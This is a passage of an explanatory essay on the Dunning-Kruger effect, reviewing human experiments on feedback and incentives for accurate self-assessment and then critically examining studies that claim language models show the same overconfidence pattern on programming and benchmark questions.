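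Krajč suggested that skill among the Prague students might not be crowded at the bottom the way it is in a Cornell class, or that the model might lack some important feature. The first suggestion does not fit the evidence very well. The midterm scores were crowded at the bottom, much as the model assumes, yet the model fitted the midterm predictions worse than those for the final, where scores were closer to a bell curve.

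The model did better on a laboratory task in which students added up sets of five two-digit numbers. It needed only moderate errors to fit the results, and smaller ones when the students repeated the task at the end of the semester. But the students had overrated their scores by an average of only 0.6 sums the first time, so there was little to explain. The measure of fit was also lenient, since it compared how many people claimed each score with how many the model predicted would. Those totals can match even if the model is wrong about which people overrate themselves.

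### The case for better information

A stronger argument for Krajč and Ortmann's side is what happens when people learn more about where they stand. If weak students misjudge their rank because grades and first impressions are poor signals, better signals should help them more than they help strong students. The Prague class gave some support for this. The bottom quartile overrated its rank by 53 percentile points in the first week, 56 just before the midterm and 29 before the final. The top quartile underrated itself by 8 points each time.

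In *How to undo biased self-assessments*, Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009) reported that the unskilled improved their self-assessments the most in a field and a laboratory experiment, and suggested that unskilled people may not be doomed to remain unaware. In *Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?*, Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann (2012) pursued the question, again rewarding accurate judgments in a natural and a more controlled setting.

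Some of the improvement in Prague probably did not come from better self-knowledge. In the first week, students overestimated the class's average midterm score by 21.5 points, so they had expected a much easier exam. By the final, they overestimated the average by only 4 points. Knowing how hard the exams were would have lowered everyone's inflated predictions, and the students with the most inflated ones would have improved the most. Seven fewer students also sat the final than the midterm, and if the weakest had left, the bottom quartile was a different group of students on each exam.

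The laboratory tasks isolate the effect of feedback better. Before the second round, Krajč told a random half of the students their first-round score, the average score and the share of people who had done better. Those students overrated their rank by 2 percentile points on the sums and not at all on a quiz about countries' populations, while the other students overrated theirs by 16 and 20 points. On the quiz, however, the informed students' individual errors were as widely scattered as the others', so feedback removed the group's optimism without making its members better at judging their own rank. The experiment had only about 45 students, and the difference on the quiz was only marginally significant.

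Feedback doesn't always improve self-assessment. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a study of a class over a semester of exams, in which good students learned to predict their results more accurately and the poorest did not.

Even where feedback works, it can't show whether crowding or the dual burden is the better explanation, because both predict that telling people their results will help. Under the dual burden, a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't see her mistakes by rereading her answers, but she can still read her mark. The Prague experiments do undermine the idea that weak performers keep a high opinion of themselves whatever they hear.

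### Why crowding cannot explain raw-score estimates

In the class of 100, the woman who scored 5 and guessed 8 and the man who scored 15 and guessed 18 both overestimated their scores by three questions. The number of people with scores close to hers affects her error only when she converts her score into a rank. If weak and strong performers had equal insight, as the account supposes, their raw-score errors should be about equal, except near zero or full marks.

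The bottom and top quartiles misjudge their scores by very different amounts. Across the four tests that Ehrlinger and colleagues pooled, the bottom quartile thought it had answered about 66% of the questions correctly but got 33%, while the top quartile thought 83% and got 89%. The floor at zero can't explain this on most of the tests, since the bottom quartile in the 1999 grammar study got 9.2 questions out of 20 right and had ample room to guess too low. Dunning gives an example from medical training, where students with the lowest grades in a clinical placement, a D+, expected a B+ on average. They were predicting a grade, so they didn't have to compare themselves with anyone.

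So crowding can help explain only percentile estimates. In language models, likewise, it could matter in a study that ranks models against one another but not in one that asks a model how many answers it got right.

### Errors about oneself and errors about classmates

How much of the error in people's percentile estimates is left for crowding to explain? The what-if calculation by Ehrlinger and colleagues, which put true scores in place of people's estimates, helps to answer this. It rests on a formula that the researchers fitted separately to each of the four studies:

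estimated rank = constant + B₁ × own estimated score + B₂ × estimated average score + personal remainder

Across the four studies, B₁ averaged 1.00 and B₂ averaged −0.56, with scores in percent. People who thought they had scored one point higher ranked themselves one percentile higher, and people who thought the class had scored one point higher ranked themselves about half a percentile lower.

Suppose a student thinks she got 80% and the class averaged 60%, and she puts herself at the 75th percentile. If she really got 50%, the researchers replace the 80 with 50 and keep everything else the same, including the remainder, which is the part of her estimate peculiar to her. With the average weights, her estimate falls by 30 points to the 45th percentile. If the class really averaged 70%, replacing only the 60 with 70 lowers her original estimate to about the 69th percentile.

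The separate studies are less uniform than the pooled averages suggest.

| Quartile and test | Estimated rank | With own score corrected | With class average corrected | Actual rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom, logic | 62 | 40 | 66 | 12 |
| Bottom, grammar | 61 | 42 | 62 | 10 |
| Bottom, Wason puzzles | 53 | 12 | 59 | 13 |
| Bottom, exam | 61 | 36 | 66 | 15 |
| Top, logic | 69 | 78 | 68 | 86 |
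| Top, grammar | 70 | 67 | 76 | 89 |
| Top, Wason puzzles | 79 | 88 | 90 | 90 |
| Top, exam | 73 | 79 | 79 | 87 |

If the students in the bottom quartile had known their own scores, their error would have disappeared on the Wason puzzles. On the other tests it would have shrunk by between a bit over a third, on the grammar test, and a bit over half, on the exam. The paper's abstract attributes the weakest students' optimism to a lack of insight into their own errors rather than to mistaken assessments of their peers, but that claim is too strong for the grammar test.

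The correction may also move a person's rank too far when it changes their score. The weight on a person's own score comes from comparing people with one another, and a generally optimistic person will give both a high score and a high rank. This makes the rank look more dependent on the score than it is.

Kruger and Dunning argued that top students underestimate their rank because they overestimate their classmates. Over the four studies, top students overestimated the average score by 13 percentage points, compared with 8 for the bottom quartile. The explanation fits the grammar test well, since knowing the class average would have raised the top students' estimated rank, and knowing their own scores would have lowered it a little. It fails on the logic test, where top students thought the average was 63.7% when it was 64.7%, and underestimated their rank because they underestimated their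 own scores.

The formula adds its terms, so correcting both scores at once would have lowered the bottom quartile's estimate of its rank from the 58th percentile to about the 33rd. That is still about 20 points above its actual rank, the 13th. Crowding could account for some of this gap, because a student who knows her own score and the class average still doesn't know how many people scored below her, which depends on how the scores are spread. A general reluctance to claim a low rank could also account for some of it.

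The Prague data suggest that reluctance to admit a low rank played a part. In the model, people at the very bottom should often place themselves correctly, and in the four-level example 46% of those at the lowest level do. Yet no student in any of Krajč's experiments claimed a rank in the lowest fifth of the group. Krajč thought that the students might not have trusted the researchers to keep their answers confidential, or that admitting to such a low rank might have been embarrassing or hurt their self-esteem.

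## Paying people to judge themselves accurately

The Prague students may have avoided claiming a low rank because they did not trust the researchers, or because they could not accept such a rank themselves. The experiment could not separate these reasons, and Krajč and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

Critics who say people lack an incentive to judge themselves accurately may mean any of three things, and money should affect each differently.

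People may misjudge their test scores because they don't think carefully about them. To accurately estimate her score on a twenty-question test, a student has to go back over her answers, judge how likely each one is to be right, and add up those chances. If nobody pays her to be accurate, she may just write down a number that sounds about right. If the whole class writes down something like 65%, the weakest students will overestimate their scores the most, even if they could judge their answers as well as anyone.

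People may rate themselves higher than they believe they deserve, to impress the researcher. Weak performers have the most reason to do this, since strong performers can be modest and still look good.

Or they may mean that people sincerely believe something flattering because they want to, a motive psychologists call self-enhancement. Someone who believes her inflated number will still give it if a researcher pays her to be honest.

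Paying people for accuracy should correct careless self-assessments if thinking harder helps, and it should stop people from boasting if they value the money more than making a good impression. It has less effect on sincere beliefs, especially if the researcher offers the money after those beliefs have formed.

Economists call unpaid judgments "cheap talk". Andreas Ortmann, who helped devise the crowding explanation, and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig named payment as an important difference between experiments in economics and in psychology, according to *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025).

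### Three experiments with incentives

Ehrlinger and colleagues compared people who had an incentive to judge themselves accurately with people who did not. They predicted that incentives would make no difference, because weak performers can't see their mistakes however hard they try.

The researchers ran the first of these experiments at a trap and skeet shooting competition, where they recruited 46 people for $5 each. Nearly all the participants owned a gun, and they averaged 34.5 years of experience with firearms. They took a ten-question test of gun knowledge and safety, with four options per question, and rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. Before the test, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants that their payment would double if their average confidence came within 5 points of their percentage score. Someone who got six questions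 right needed an average confidence between 55% and 65%.

The shooters overestimated their scores by 2.1 questions on average, and the chance to win money did not significantly improve the match between their confidence and their results. Among the weakest shooters, it seemed to increase overconfidence, though the evidence was only borderline on the measure used to decide payment.

The evidence was stronger for the shooters' estimates of their rank, but those estimates were the least trustworthy measure in the study. The researchers asked people to imagine 100 competitors and say where they would rank, and some shooters seem to have misunderstood the question. Three who each thought they had got nine questions right gave their rank as 1, 10 and 94.

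The second experiment raised the stakes. In a laboratory, 57 students took a 20-question logic test. Afterwards, the researchers offered some of them $100 for stating exactly how many questions they had got right, and showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills to prove that the money was real. An estimate within one question of the truth would win a smaller prize. (The paper gives it as $30 in one place and $25 in another.)

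Nobody won the $100, and only two students won the smaller prize. The offer did not significantly change students' estimates of their score or their rank, and the weakest students responded to it no differently from the rest.

In the third experiment the incentive was social. Forty-two students took a ten-question logic test. The researchers told some of them beforehand that a professor would interview them for five to ten minutes about the reasons for their answers, and had them sign a form agreeing to an audio recording. These students gave higher estimates of how many questions they had got right than the others did. Expecting the interview raised the weakest students' estimates of their rank more than those of stronger students.

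The table combines people with and without incentives. Each pair of figures gives the actual result first and the estimate second.

| | Gun club | Logic test, $100 prize | Logic test, interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 46 | 57 | 42 |
| When they learned of the incentive | Before the test | After the test | Before the test |
| Bottom quartile, rank | 11th; 64th | 14th; 59th | 17th; 64th |
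| Bottom quartile, right answers | 0.7; 3.8 of 10 | 8.3; 12.0 of 20 | 5.0; 6.6 of 10 |
| People in the bottom quartile | About 8 | 16 | About 11 |
| Effect on the weakest | Somewhat more overconfident | None found | More overconfident about rank |

The figure of 0.7 right answers at the gun club is odd, because blind guessing would average 2.5. It may be a misprint. If it is correct, most of the weakest shooters could not have won the money. Confidence ratings could not go below 25%, so nobody with fewer than two right answers could come within 5 points of their score.

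### What the three experiments could detect

The lack of winners of the $100 prize is less surprising than it sounds, because few people can name their exact score. The students overestimated their scores on the logic test by an average of 1.4 questions, and their errors had a standard deviation of about 3.5 questions. With errors like that, about one student in ten would guess the exact score. If half the students were in the paid group, one would expect around three winners, and around six more within one question. The paid students did worse than that, so there is no sign that the money made their estimates more accurate.

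The offer was also worth less than $100 to any one student. Suppose a typical student in the bottom quartile overestimated her score by 3.7 questions, with the scatter that the published statistics imply. Her chance of winning either prize was small, and the two together were worth about $10 to her on average. If she had removed the bias but kept the same scatter, they would have been worth about $19. An extra $9 might stop someone from boasting, but it could easily fail to make her think less of her ability.

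The samples were small. The weakest quarter of the students in the $100 experiment was 16 people, about eight of whom were offered the money. If the offer had halved their overestimate, a simple comparison of the two groups would have found a significant difference less than one time in five. Even if the offer had eliminated the average overestimate across the whole class, the comparison would have detected this only about one time in three. The researchers' own analysis used every student and allowed for skill, which improves these odds somewhat, but it could still have missed a modest benefit.

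An offer made after the test can stop students from exaggerating and perhaps make them reconsider their answers, but it can't change how the questions felt while they were working. In Critcher and Dunning's experiment with labels, people's opinions of their ability affected their estimates only when they heard the label before the test. If that is right, the $100 came too late to change the impression on which the students based their estimates. The gun club experiment doesn't have this weakness, but it had fewer people and a much smaller prize. The researchers also told every shooter, paid or not, that they cared about how well confidence matched correctness and not about how many answers were right, so the unpaid control group had already heard a good reason not to boast.

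The students expected to defend their answers in the interview, not their estimates of how many were right, so it was not quite an incentive to judge themselves accurately. People preparing to defend their answers will look for reasons why they were correct, and finding such reasons may well make people more confident. Other studies that Ehrlinger and colleagues cite found the opposite effect. In one, students who expected to discuss their quiz answers with a group of peers were less overconfident. In another, people who had to justify their self-evaluations gave more modest and more accurate ones.

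The three experiments are good evidence against the claim that weak performers know how poorly they did and will admit it for a reasonable sum, but much weaker evidence that money has no effect.

### Larger paid studies

Studies with more people, several of which Bröder and colleagues review, have mostly found that money raises confidence without making it more accurate. Lebreton and his co-workers paid people for accurate confidence ratings on simple visual and learning tasks. The ratings went up, and larger rewards raised them more, but performance did not improve. In Lebreton's experiments, the threat of losing money for inaccuracy somewhat reduced overconfidence. Krawczyk found that payment strengthened people's tendency to rate themselves above average.

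Bröder and colleagues suggest that confidence rises because the prospect of winning money cheers people up, and cheerful people are more optimistic about everything, including their answers. This would also explain why the weakest shooters became more confident when they could win an extra $5. The mood explanation is still a conjecture in most of these studies, but in one of them the researchers measured people's mood and found that it accounted for the rise in confidence.

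In two studies of real exams, offering students money for accurate estimates of their marks reduced overconfidence, but only because those students got better marks. A student who predicts 80 and then works until she gets 80 has not learned to judge herself better. This is a general problem with paying for accurate predictions, because people can change the result to match the prediction.

Bröder and colleagues designed two experiments to avoid it, with 128 and 129 people, most of them students. Participants saw 60 words one at a time and, after each, estimated the chance that they would remember it later. Someone could cheat by rehearsing six words, predicting 100% for those and 0% for the rest, and then recalling only those six. To prevent this, the researchers paid everyone for the words they remembered, at a rate that rose with each extra word, so that people who forgot on purpose always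 lost more money than they gained. Half of the participants could also win or lose up to 5 cents per word on their predictions.

In the first experiment, people with money on their predictions gave themselves an average 50% chance of remembering a word, compared with 38% for the others. Both groups remembered between 36% and 39% of the words. In the second experiment, the average predictions were 53% and 44%, and both groups remembered a little over 43%. So people were about right on average without money at stake, and payment made them overconfident. In the first experiment, payment also made people slightly better at telling which words they would remember, but this improvement did not appear reliably in the second.

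The researchers acknowledge a flaw in their payment rule, which paid in proportion to how far a prediction was from 50%. Someone who thought she had a 60% chance of remembering a word would earn most on average by saying 100%, with an expected gain of 1 cent instead of the 0.2 cents she could expect from saying 60%. But the rule also encourages people to say 0% for any word they think they will probably forget, and most words fell into that group, so it would be more likely to lower the average prediction than to raise it. The choice of rule matters in the same way when developers reward a machine in training for its stated confidence.

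*Overconfidence is universal?*, a 2018 study of Canadians of European and East Asian descent, Hong Kong Chinese and Japanese people, examined how people judge their rank instead of single answers. The study reports that all four groups overrated their standing on an empathy test more when the researchers paid for accuracy. Before taking the test, they placed themselves 9 to 14 points too high. After taking it, all the groups but the Japanese improved their estimates by lowering them 4 to 8 points.

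Very large sums have not helped much with reasoning either. Bröder and colleagues summarise a study in which Enke and his colleagues offered people in Kenya roughly a month's income for avoiding classic errors in judgment. The participants spent longer on the problems but were barely more accurate. One problem was the Wason selection task, which Kruger and Dunning used in 1999, and money helped only with an easy version of it. Enke and his colleagues paid people for right answers, not for judging themselves accurately, but their results bear on the idea that people would do better if they tried harder. If a month's income can't get people to solve the ordinary version of the puzzle, a smaller sum is unlikely to help them see that their solution is wrong.

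None of these larger studies was mainly about weak performers, so payment may still affect weak and strong performers differently. But the studies make it unlikely that Ehrlinger and colleagues missed a large benefit because their samples were small.

### When the result matters less to people

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to be accurate but doesn't remove any reason they had to flatter themselves. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, tested for that motive by weakening it instead. After people took a test, the researchers told them it measured something they had less reason to care about.

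The researchers gave 143 students ten visual puns to solve in ten minutes. In one, the word "history" appears three times in a row, and the answer is "history repeating itself". They chose this task because it could pass as a test of many abilities. After the students finished, the researchers told some that it measured "visual aptitude". They told others that it measured language ability, which they linked to things that people stereotypically associate with women, such as close relationships and a career as a teacher or school counselor. In a trial run with 40 other students, 75% thought that the language version would matter less to men than to women. The 143 students then estimated their percentile.

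If the weak students could not tell how badly they had done, a new description of the test should not have made their estimates more accurate. The table shows the estimates that the researchers' fitted lines predict for students near the bottom and the top of the group.

| Group | Number of people | Guess at the 12.5th percentile | Guess at the 87.5th percentile | Correlation of guess with rank |
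| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, visual aptitude | About 37 | 51 | 72 | .37 |
| Women, visual aptitude | About 59 | 48 | 69 | .43 |
| Men, language ability | About 19 | 31 | 89 | .88 |
| Women, language ability | 24 | 57 | 66 | .16 |

Men who thought the test measured language ability judged themselves much more accurately than men who thought it measured visual aptitude, among both the weakest and the strongest scorers. The weakest still overrated themselves by about 19 points, half as much as the weakest men in the visual aptitude group. Women told that it measured language ability made guesses almost unrelated to their results, and 21 of the 24 rated themselves average or above.

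A simple stereotype can't explain the men's results. If men had reasoned that women are better at language, all of them should have lowered their guesses, but the best men raised theirs. A stereotype could more easily explain the women's results, as Kim and colleagues concede. Women who heard that the test measured something women are good at may have concluded that they had done well, even if they had no wish to flatter themselves.

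The evidence for the men comes from only about 19 people. Their correlation of .88 is extremely high for this kind of estimate, where the usual figure is nearer .4 or .5. The researchers also didn't tell any group of women that the test mattered less to women, which would have been the obvious check. They gave the new label after the test, and Critcher and Dunning's labels had no effect when given then.

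The choice of task may explain part of the difference. People usually know whether they have solved a visual pun, so weak students have fairly good information about how many they solved. On a grammar test they often lack this information, because a wrong rule feels like a correct one. When people have the information, a wish to look good can lead them to ignore it, and removing that wish can lead them to use it. When they lack it, neither money nor indifference to looking good should help much. Both results could therefore be right for the tasks tested.

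### Good news and bad news

Wanting to think well of oneself would better explain the Dunning-Kruger effect if someone could show how it produces larger errors among weak performers than among strong ones. Research on how people learn about themselves suggests one mechanism. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* summarises experiments that give people noisy information about their own ability and compare their new beliefs with those Bayes' rule would give. People generally change their beliefs less than the rule implies. In work by Möbius and colleagues on tasks that people cared about, participants also gave more weight to good news than to bad.

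Over time, discounting bad news more than good news would produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern. A strong student gets mostly good news and ends up with a roughly accurate opinion of herself, while a weak student gets mostly bad news, discounts it, and keeps an opinion that is too high. Because both treat evidence the same way, this explanation doesn't require weak students to have less insight into their own ability. But other experiments on how people update their beliefs have not always found this asymmetry, so the mechanism is possible but not established.

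### Feedback that people can use

If weak performers lack information, telling them their results should help more than paying them. The Prague experiments fit this, but every student could win money, so the effect of payment can't be isolated. Krajč and colleagues had too few students to vary both payment and feedback, and chose feedback because earlier evidence suggested that it mattered more. The prize for each question was five hours' pay, but only the best of about 50 predictions won it, so an average student could expect around six minutes' pay.

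The prize for exam predictions stayed the same all semester. But students overestimated their scores by an average of 33 points out of 100 in the first week and only 14 before the final, partly because they had learned how hard the exams were.

In the published version of this work, Ryvkin and colleagues found that feedback improved students' estimates of their scores fairly evenly across the class. Unskilled students still made some errors in estimating their rank, which the researchers attribute partly to self-image and partly to differences in how people gather information. A student who has seen her own marks has little room to misremember them, but she has more room to flatter herself about how she compares with others.

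*The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* (Nakamoto and Mori, 2025) reports an experiment with a larger prize and a simpler task. At a Japanese university, 128 students had five minutes to type up to 75 numbers of 12 digits each. Before starting, each student set a goal for how many to type. Students who reached their goal earned 20 yen for every number in it, and those who missed it earned nothing for typing. The students were in groups that had different information when they set their goals.

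| What students knew beforehand | People | Average goal | Average typed correctly | Reached their goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 31 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 23% |
| Their own result in a practice round | 34 | 24.9 | 28.0 | 76% |
| How 30 other students had done | 30 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 70% |
| Both | 33 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 88% |

This rule rewards caution more than accuracy. A student who expects to type about 26 numbers, give or take about six, earns the most on average by setting a goal of about 20. The students without feedback set goals twice as high, and most earned only their attendance fee. They had a financial reason to think carefully, but it didn't help because they didn't know how fast they could type 12-digit numbers. Five minutes of practice, or one chart of other people's scores, corrected most of the error.

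Nakamoto and Mori found no difference between slow and fast typists in this group, who all tended to aim too high. The metacognitive explanation would predict this, since a person doesn't need to type well to see how many numbers she has typed. With only 31 people, though, the test is weak.

Nakamoto and Mori also list earlier experiments on feedback and self-assessment, and note whether each one paid participants for performance or accuracy. Eight of the 16 experiments in their table did. All eight also gave participants feedback, and the experiments without feedback paid at most an attendance fee. So these experiments can't separate the effect of money from the effect of information, which makes Ehrlinger and colleagues' small experiments more valuable than their size suggests.

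Feedback can also fail to improve self-assessment. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 doctors in training who received feedback on their diagnoses with 35 who did not. Overall, feedback did not make their confidence match their accuracy any better. Both groups were equally overconfident on the cases they got wrong, but the doctors with feedback were less confident on the cases they got right. Feedback seems to have lowered their confidence without helping them recognize their mistakes.

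### Players who know their rating

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* concludes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get it in life. Tournament chess players do get it, yet the rated players whom Patrick Heck and his colleagues surveyed for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* still overrated themselves, and the weakest players did so the most.

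Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because a player only has to remember a number she already knows. Boasting is also a weak explanation, since the surveys were anonymous. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% of the players thought their ratings were too low, four times as many as thought they were too high.

Some of the overconfident players could have been right, because a rating reflects past games and lags behind a player who is improving quickly. The researchers checked the ratings a year later, and only 11.3% of these players had reached the level they had claimed.

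In an earlier field survey, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked poker and chess players to forecast their tournament results. Both groups were too optimistic. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise no better than random guesses, while the chess players' were informed, and stronger chess players forecast better than weaker ones. Poker depends more on luck, and its players know less about their opponents, so the difference between the games fits the view that people judge themselves better when they have better information. It is harder to explain in this way why stronger chess players forecast better, since ratings are public to weak and strong players alike.

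In the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Dunning gives the dual-burden explanation. It could apply to the chess survey even though players can read their ratings without judging their own moves, because a player can accept the number and still think it unfair. A weak player often can't see which move lost the game, so she may blame a bad day or a lucky opponent and conclude that she is better than her results. A strong player can find the mistake and knows that it was hers. On this reading, a weak player can excuse her losses because she doesn't see her mistakes, and she accepts the excuse because she wants to think well of herself.

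## Programming questions: the same pattern in language models

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* that, like people, language models answering programming questions overestimate their results most where they do worst. They also argued that three of the usual explanations for this pattern in people do not apply directly to machines. Both claims need checking, because a model whose confidence was unrelated to its skill in each programming language would produce much the same pattern.

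### Six models and 37 programming languages

The researchers built multiple-choice questions from CodeNet, a public collection of programming problems, to test whether a model could write, understand and repair code and get its syntax right. Twenty-five of the languages, including Python and COBOL, had 1,000 questions each. Some rarer languages had fewer, down to 118 for Ada and 90 for Ceylon.

The six models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, a mid-sized DeepSeek model, and three small models (Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4). All came out between 2023 and early 2025, so they are several generations old. In September 2026, Microsoft's page for the paper still listed only the original preprint, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer models.

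The language results are probably out of date too. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested newer models on nine programming languages. In several cases the models did about as well in less common languages, such as Lua, Haskell and Racket, as in Python and Java. They did far worse in Gleam and MoonBit, which have almost no training material. A repeat of the Microsoft study today might have to use languages like these two to find many low scores.

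The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For *absolute confidence*, a model rated its confidence in each answer with a number. For *relative confidence*, the researchers gave it two questions at a time, and it chose the one it was more confident of answering. They considered absolute numbers coarse and hoped that choices would reveal finer differences. They converted the choices into Elo ratings by treating each question as a chess player and each choice as a win for the preferred question. They also used TrueSkill, a rating system designed for video games.

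For example, suppose questions A, B and C all start at 1,000. The model prefers A to B, so A rises to 1,200 and B falls to 800. It then prefers A to C. The formula gave A a 76% chance of winning that comparison, so A gains only 96 points and C loses 96. Rescaling the final ratings to run from 0 to 100, as the researchers did, puts B at 0, C at 21 and A at 100.

The researchers looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect in two comparisons. One compared models with each other, with weak models standing in for weak students. The other compared programming languages within a single model, which is more like comparing one student's results in 37 subjects. It therefore resembles the studies of hard and easy tests more than the 1999 experiments. The researchers concluded that less competent models, and models working in rare languages, were more overconfident. Mistral and Phi-3 showed the pattern across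 languages less clearly because they did badly overall and were generally overconfident.

### What the tables measure

The paper's figures show the familiar pattern of confidence exceeding accuracy by more where accuracy is low. The tables instead correlate performance with absolute confidence minus relative confidence, and the correlation is positive.

That difference cannot measure overestimation, because neither of the two numbers in it depends on how many answers are right. A model that predicted it would get every question right could make the same choices between pairs as one that predicted it would get every question wrong, and both would then receive the same relative scores. In the example above, whenever one question gained points, another lost the same number, so the ratings always average 1,000. After stretching, the average depends only on how far the highest and lowest ratings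 are from 1,000.

If average relative confidence changes little from one language to the next, the difference mostly follows absolute confidence. The positive correlation would then mean that models were more confident where they did better, which is a sign of some insight. If the difference measured overconfidence instead, a positive correlation would mean that the best performers were the most overconfident, which is the reverse of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

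The tables also mistakenly give identical correlations and p-values for the comparison of 37 languages and the comparison of six models. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were none.) The same correlation should have a higher p-value when there are fewer data points. A correlation of .80 has a p-value of about three in a billion across 37 languages, but about .056 across six models, which misses the usual threshold for significance. Perhaps someone copied one table into the other, or ran both analyses on the same pooled data. Either way, the case for the effect in code models depends on the paper's figures rather than these tables.

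### A model that always says 85%

Suppose a model gives 85% as its confidence in every answer, whatever the programming language. It gets 80% of the Python questions right, 60% of the Haskell questions and 35% of the Ceylon questions, so it overestimates its accuracy by 5, 25 and 50 percentage points. Its overconfidence rises by exactly as much as its accuracy falls. A weaker model that also gives 85% every time will look more overconfident, although neither model's confidence distinguishes the questions it is likely to get right from the ones it is likely to get wrong.

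This is the straight line from Krueger and Mueller's argument, with a slope of zero. The statistical explanation therefore applies to machines unchanged, because it requires only a loose link between estimates and results, whether a student or a program made the estimates.

Some real models come close to this. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows two of the models.

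| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro: right | Stated | Error | Claude Haiku 4.5: right | Stated | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (school science) | 92.0% | 99.9% | +7.9 | 92.6% | 93.7% | +1.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 89.4% | 98.4% | +9.0 | 82.9% | 74.0% | −8.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 82.1% | 99.9% | +17.8 | 80.1% | 87.9% | +7.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options) | 60.3% | 99.9% | +39.6 | 45.9% | 88.2% | +42.3 |

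Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost total confidence in its answers on every test. It overestimated its accuracy by 8 to 40 points, and the size of the overestimate varied only because its accuracy did.

The study's main result, which compares models, is much weaker. It depends on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which averaged 23.3% accuracy and 95.7% confidence. But Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. A fault in collecting or marking the answers is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge. The pattern doesn't hold among the other three models. The most accurate overestimated its accuracy by 19 percentage points, the next by 11 and the least accurate by 27.

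Some of the confidence data also look wrong. Ghosh and Panday report a mean of 86.0 and a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings, and take the wide spread as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question. But ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 35. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is impossible too. Either these are misprints or some of the recorded ratings lie outside the scale.

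Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence that models don't adjust their confidence enough for difficulty. They fixed their main analyses in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from the law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones.

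In one set of questions, the researchers varied the difficulty but kept the subject the same. They gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age of death. The model also stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from American life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, when the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when the real chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the real chance rose by 82, a slope of a little over a half.

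Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of this effect, citing Krueger and Mueller. But how far confidence lagged behind difficulty varied enormously between models. Overconfidence hardly grew with difficulty in models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely fell as questions got harder, so its overconfidence grew almost as much as its accuracy dropped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose confidence hardly changed in Ghosh and Panday's tests, was among the best calibrated here, with average confidence of 53.4% and a score of 53.8%. Whether a model's confidence stays flat can therefore depend on how researchers ask for it, and perhaps on whether the question makes its difficulty obvious, as a 1-year range does.

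Luck with the questions matters less in the Microsoft study than it did for students. If a model's true accuracy is near 50%, chance would typically move its measured accuracy by about 5 points on the 90 Ceylon questions and by less than 2 points on a set of 1,000.

As in the human studies, the arithmetic doesn't explain why confidence is so flat, or why it is flat at 85% and not at 50%.

### The distribution of performers

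The Microsoft researchers argued that three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for people do not apply directly to AI models. These are inflated prior beliefs, the distribution of performers and the lack of an incentive to be accurate. They argued that the metacognitive explanation might apply. The explanation based on prior beliefs depends on models' estimates of their own ability, and the one based on incentives depends on how developers reward models in training. The researchers' argument about distribution can be tested on the study's own results.

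Krajč and Ortmann's crowding account concerns people's estimates of their rank. The models in the Microsoft study rated only their confidence in their answers, not their skill relative to other models, so crowding could not have distorted their estimates.

The population also differed from a class at Cornell because the researchers assembled it from six models and 37 languages. Adding twenty obscure languages would have made low scores more common without changing any model's confidence in a Python answer. The choice of models and languages did affect how strong the pattern looked, because a model with about the same accuracy in every language can show little trend.

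The researchers were right that crowding cannot explain their results, but that is because of the study's design rather than anything specific to machines. Crowding could still mislead models asked to rank themselves against close rivals.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. In that study, models judged how risky it is to do business with a merchant, and scored their own work and each other's. Models with weaker work overrated themselves more, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored themselves lower than the other models scored them. This resembles the human pattern, including top performers' tendency to underrate themselves.

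But the comparison is with the other models' opinions, which can be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored itself 0.31 below the consensus of the other models and 0.20 above human experts, so it underrated itself by the models' standard and slightly overrated itself by the experts'. Regression applies here as well, since a model whose work gets a low score from others can easily give itself a higher one. Crowding could still have little effect because these were scores, not ranks.

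### Whether weaker models judge themselves worse

The metacognitive explanation could also apply to a language model answering programming questions. In most popular languages, the first item in a list is number 0, but in Lua it is number 1. A model that applies the usual rule to Lua will choose a wrong answer, and if it checks the answer by the same rule, the answer will look right. A student who always writes "between you and I" misses the error for the same reason.

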